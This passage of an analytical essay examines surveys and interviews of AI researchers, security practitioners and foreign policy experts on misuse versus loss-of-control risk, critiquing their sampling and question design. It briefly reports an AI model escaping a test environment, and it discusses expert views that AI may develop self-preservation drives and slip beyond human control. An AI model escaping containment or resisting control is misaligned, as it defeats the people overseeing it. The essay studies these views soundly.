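The study also included an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and five minutes with an excerpt isn't the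 same as years of exposure.

### Tools and agents

Field describes two clusters of expert opinion. The first sees AI as a controllable tool. Experts in this group tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

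If the field is divided like this, the size of the gap depends heavily on how many people from each cluster answer a survey. People in the first cluster, who see AI as a tool, have reason to worry mainly about misuse, because a tool can hardly rebel. Suppose the gap is 50 points in that cluster and −10 points among people who see AI as an agent. An even mixture of respondents would have a gap of 20 points. Without anyone changing their mind, the gap would be 32 points if 70% of respondents came from the tool cluster, and 8 points if 30% did.

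The real clusters are less distinct than that. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a weak threshold, and many people held beliefs from both sides. For instance, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a risk is real but overstated.

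Professional groups differed more clearly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all nine of the safety researchers' published averages are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, mostly from a fellowship program that Field attended.

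None of the nine statements was about misuse, so the survey can't measure the gap. The written comments hint at one. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert replied that the most pressing risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said people mistakenly expect the danger to come from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that build up slowly. Field selected these comments for publication, so we can't tell how common such comments were.

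### Researchers closer to the most advanced systems

The 2023 survey had too few people from industry, but "industry" includes both a bank's data team and OpenAI. Interviews with researchers at the leading companies give a better idea of what the missing people might have said. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics.

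Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons don't fit neatly under misuse or misalignment. In 18 interviews, the researcher said that automated research would make every other risk worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, the researcher worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six researchers feared that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else. That is a structural risk, and it would also be misuse if they used the power to do harm. If a survey had made these researchers choose between misuse and misalignment, many of them might have reported a preference they don't have.

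The 20 out of 25 is also not an estimate for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops on self-improving AI or personal connections. People with no interest in the subject were unlikely to be invited. The interviewers did look for dissenters, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus.

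The difference between employers is more informative than the total. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more skeptical, and some described pressure to be skeptical. One PhD student said that anyone who raises such ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that pressure affects how academics answer a questionnaire, some of the measured gap reflects which worries are respectable. An anonymous survey should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it, because people can also come to believe what their colleagues find respectable.

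Interviewees mentioned that firm believers in rapid progress leave universities to join AI companies, and skeptics pointed out that companies with investors have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do. Self-selection, commercial incentives and working closely with the systems could all explain why company researchers take these scenarios more seriously, and the interviews can't show how much each one matters.

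More answers from frontier companies might therefore have narrowed the 2023 gap. That would be consistent with *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 1,171 company employees expressed concern about control. More answers from the rest of industry might not have narrowed it, since the 14 or so industry respondents in Field's earlier survey were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated.

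Opinion may also have moved since these studies. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but we can't tell from that alone whether they feared misuse or loss of control.

### National security practitioners

People who work on national security might be expected to worry more about enemies than about AI systems themselves. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, tested this by surveying 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey ran from the end of April to mid-July 2026, ending just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

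Surveyed practitioners ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. Of these practitioners, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. The closest item to loss of control was humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which 39% included, 33 points fewer than adversarial misuse. Two randomly chosen practitioners would agree 60% of the time on whether misuse belongs in the top three, and 52% of the time on whether ceding agency does.

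The comparison favors misuse in several ways. Asking about threats to a *country* brings its enemies to mind, and the word "adversarial" reinforces this. The misuse item mentioned weapons of mass destruction, whereas the loss-of-control item described gradually ceding agency, which sounds slow and perhaps reversible. Ceding agency is also the passive kind of loss of control and involves no misaligned goals. As in other rankings, a vote for one threat left fewer for the rest. The options also appeared in the same order for everyone, which may have affected the votes.

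Respondents to the same survey ranked misuse first among threats to the nation, but they worried most about failures of human control when asked about the nation's own weapons. Their top concern about military AI was that it would make decisions move too fast for human commanders to keep up, which 62% put in their top three. This ranked above the concern that adversaries' AI would erode American technological superiority. Among the 42 people who answered a section on nuclear weapons, the main fear was an accident, such as a false warning from an AI system, rather than a deliberate attack.

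The practitioners also gave loss of control a high probability. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. Their estimates varied widely, with a quarter at 15% or below and a quarter at 75% or above. The Institute for Security and Technology announced the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* and wrote that 33% of respondents *expected* this to happen. But 33% was the median probability, not the share of respondents who expected the event, which would be zero if everyone had answered 33%.

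These practitioners apparently didn't think losing control of AI would usually be disastrous. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covered a longer period and didn't exclude misuse. If the same people answered both questions, at least 61% put the chance of losing control at 10% or more but didn't do so for such a catastrophe. Many of them would look unconcerned about misalignment in a survey about extinction, even though they see a substantial chance that AI will escape human control.

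Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered a section on cyber risks. Of these, 90% rated AI's ability to find software flaws and turn them into attacks as a high or critical risk. They agreed much less on whether people could rein in a cyber AI that went beyond its assigned task. On that question, 48% said that it "depends entirely on implementation", 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and none were highly confident.

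The two results aren't directly comparable, although agreement on misuse and a split on control seem to fit the popular claim. The first question asked how bad a risk is, and the second asked how well a remedy would work. People on both sides of the argument could also reasonably answer "it depends". To compare the two, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would have had to ask respondents to rate the risk of a rogue cyber AI on the same scale as the attacks.

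The sample is weak because the think tank recruited people through professional networks and referrals, and 111 of the 350 it invited completed the survey. The think tank also had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. If that connection attracted people worried about runaway AI, the gap in the wider security community is probably larger than 33 points.

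### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organization and think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes in the spring of 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Few respondents were AI specialists. Only 39% of those who described their background said they were familiar with the technical side of AI, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

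Misalignment is absent from the top concerns reported in CFR's survey of foreign policy experts, but this isn't evidence that they don't worry about it, because it wasn't one of the listed answers. Brandt and Segal's short summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, includes disruption of the labor market, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture (companies gaining power over the governments that should oversee them) among the top concerns. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, these were answers to a question about where slow-moving institutions would cause instability. The only other options were courts that can't handle AI-related harms and "other".

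The survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay concentrated in a few hands, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and older. This 29-point difference is larger than the 23.5 points that would separate respondents from non-respondents in the 2023 survey if the true gap were zero. Groups of experts can evidently differ that much on a single question about AI. But for a gap to vanish, they would have to differ that much in how they compare two risks, which is less likely if people who worry about one tend to worry about the other.

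One CFR question came close to a matched comparison. Respondents ranked four sources of AI-related escalation between countries, including "autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control" and AI-accelerated intelligence and cyberattack capabilities. The respondents, scale and feared outcome were the same for both, and the main difference was whether the escalation began with an inadequately controlled machine or with people using AI as a weapon. Brandt and Segal mention both dangers in their written results but give no figures for how often respondents ranked one above the other.
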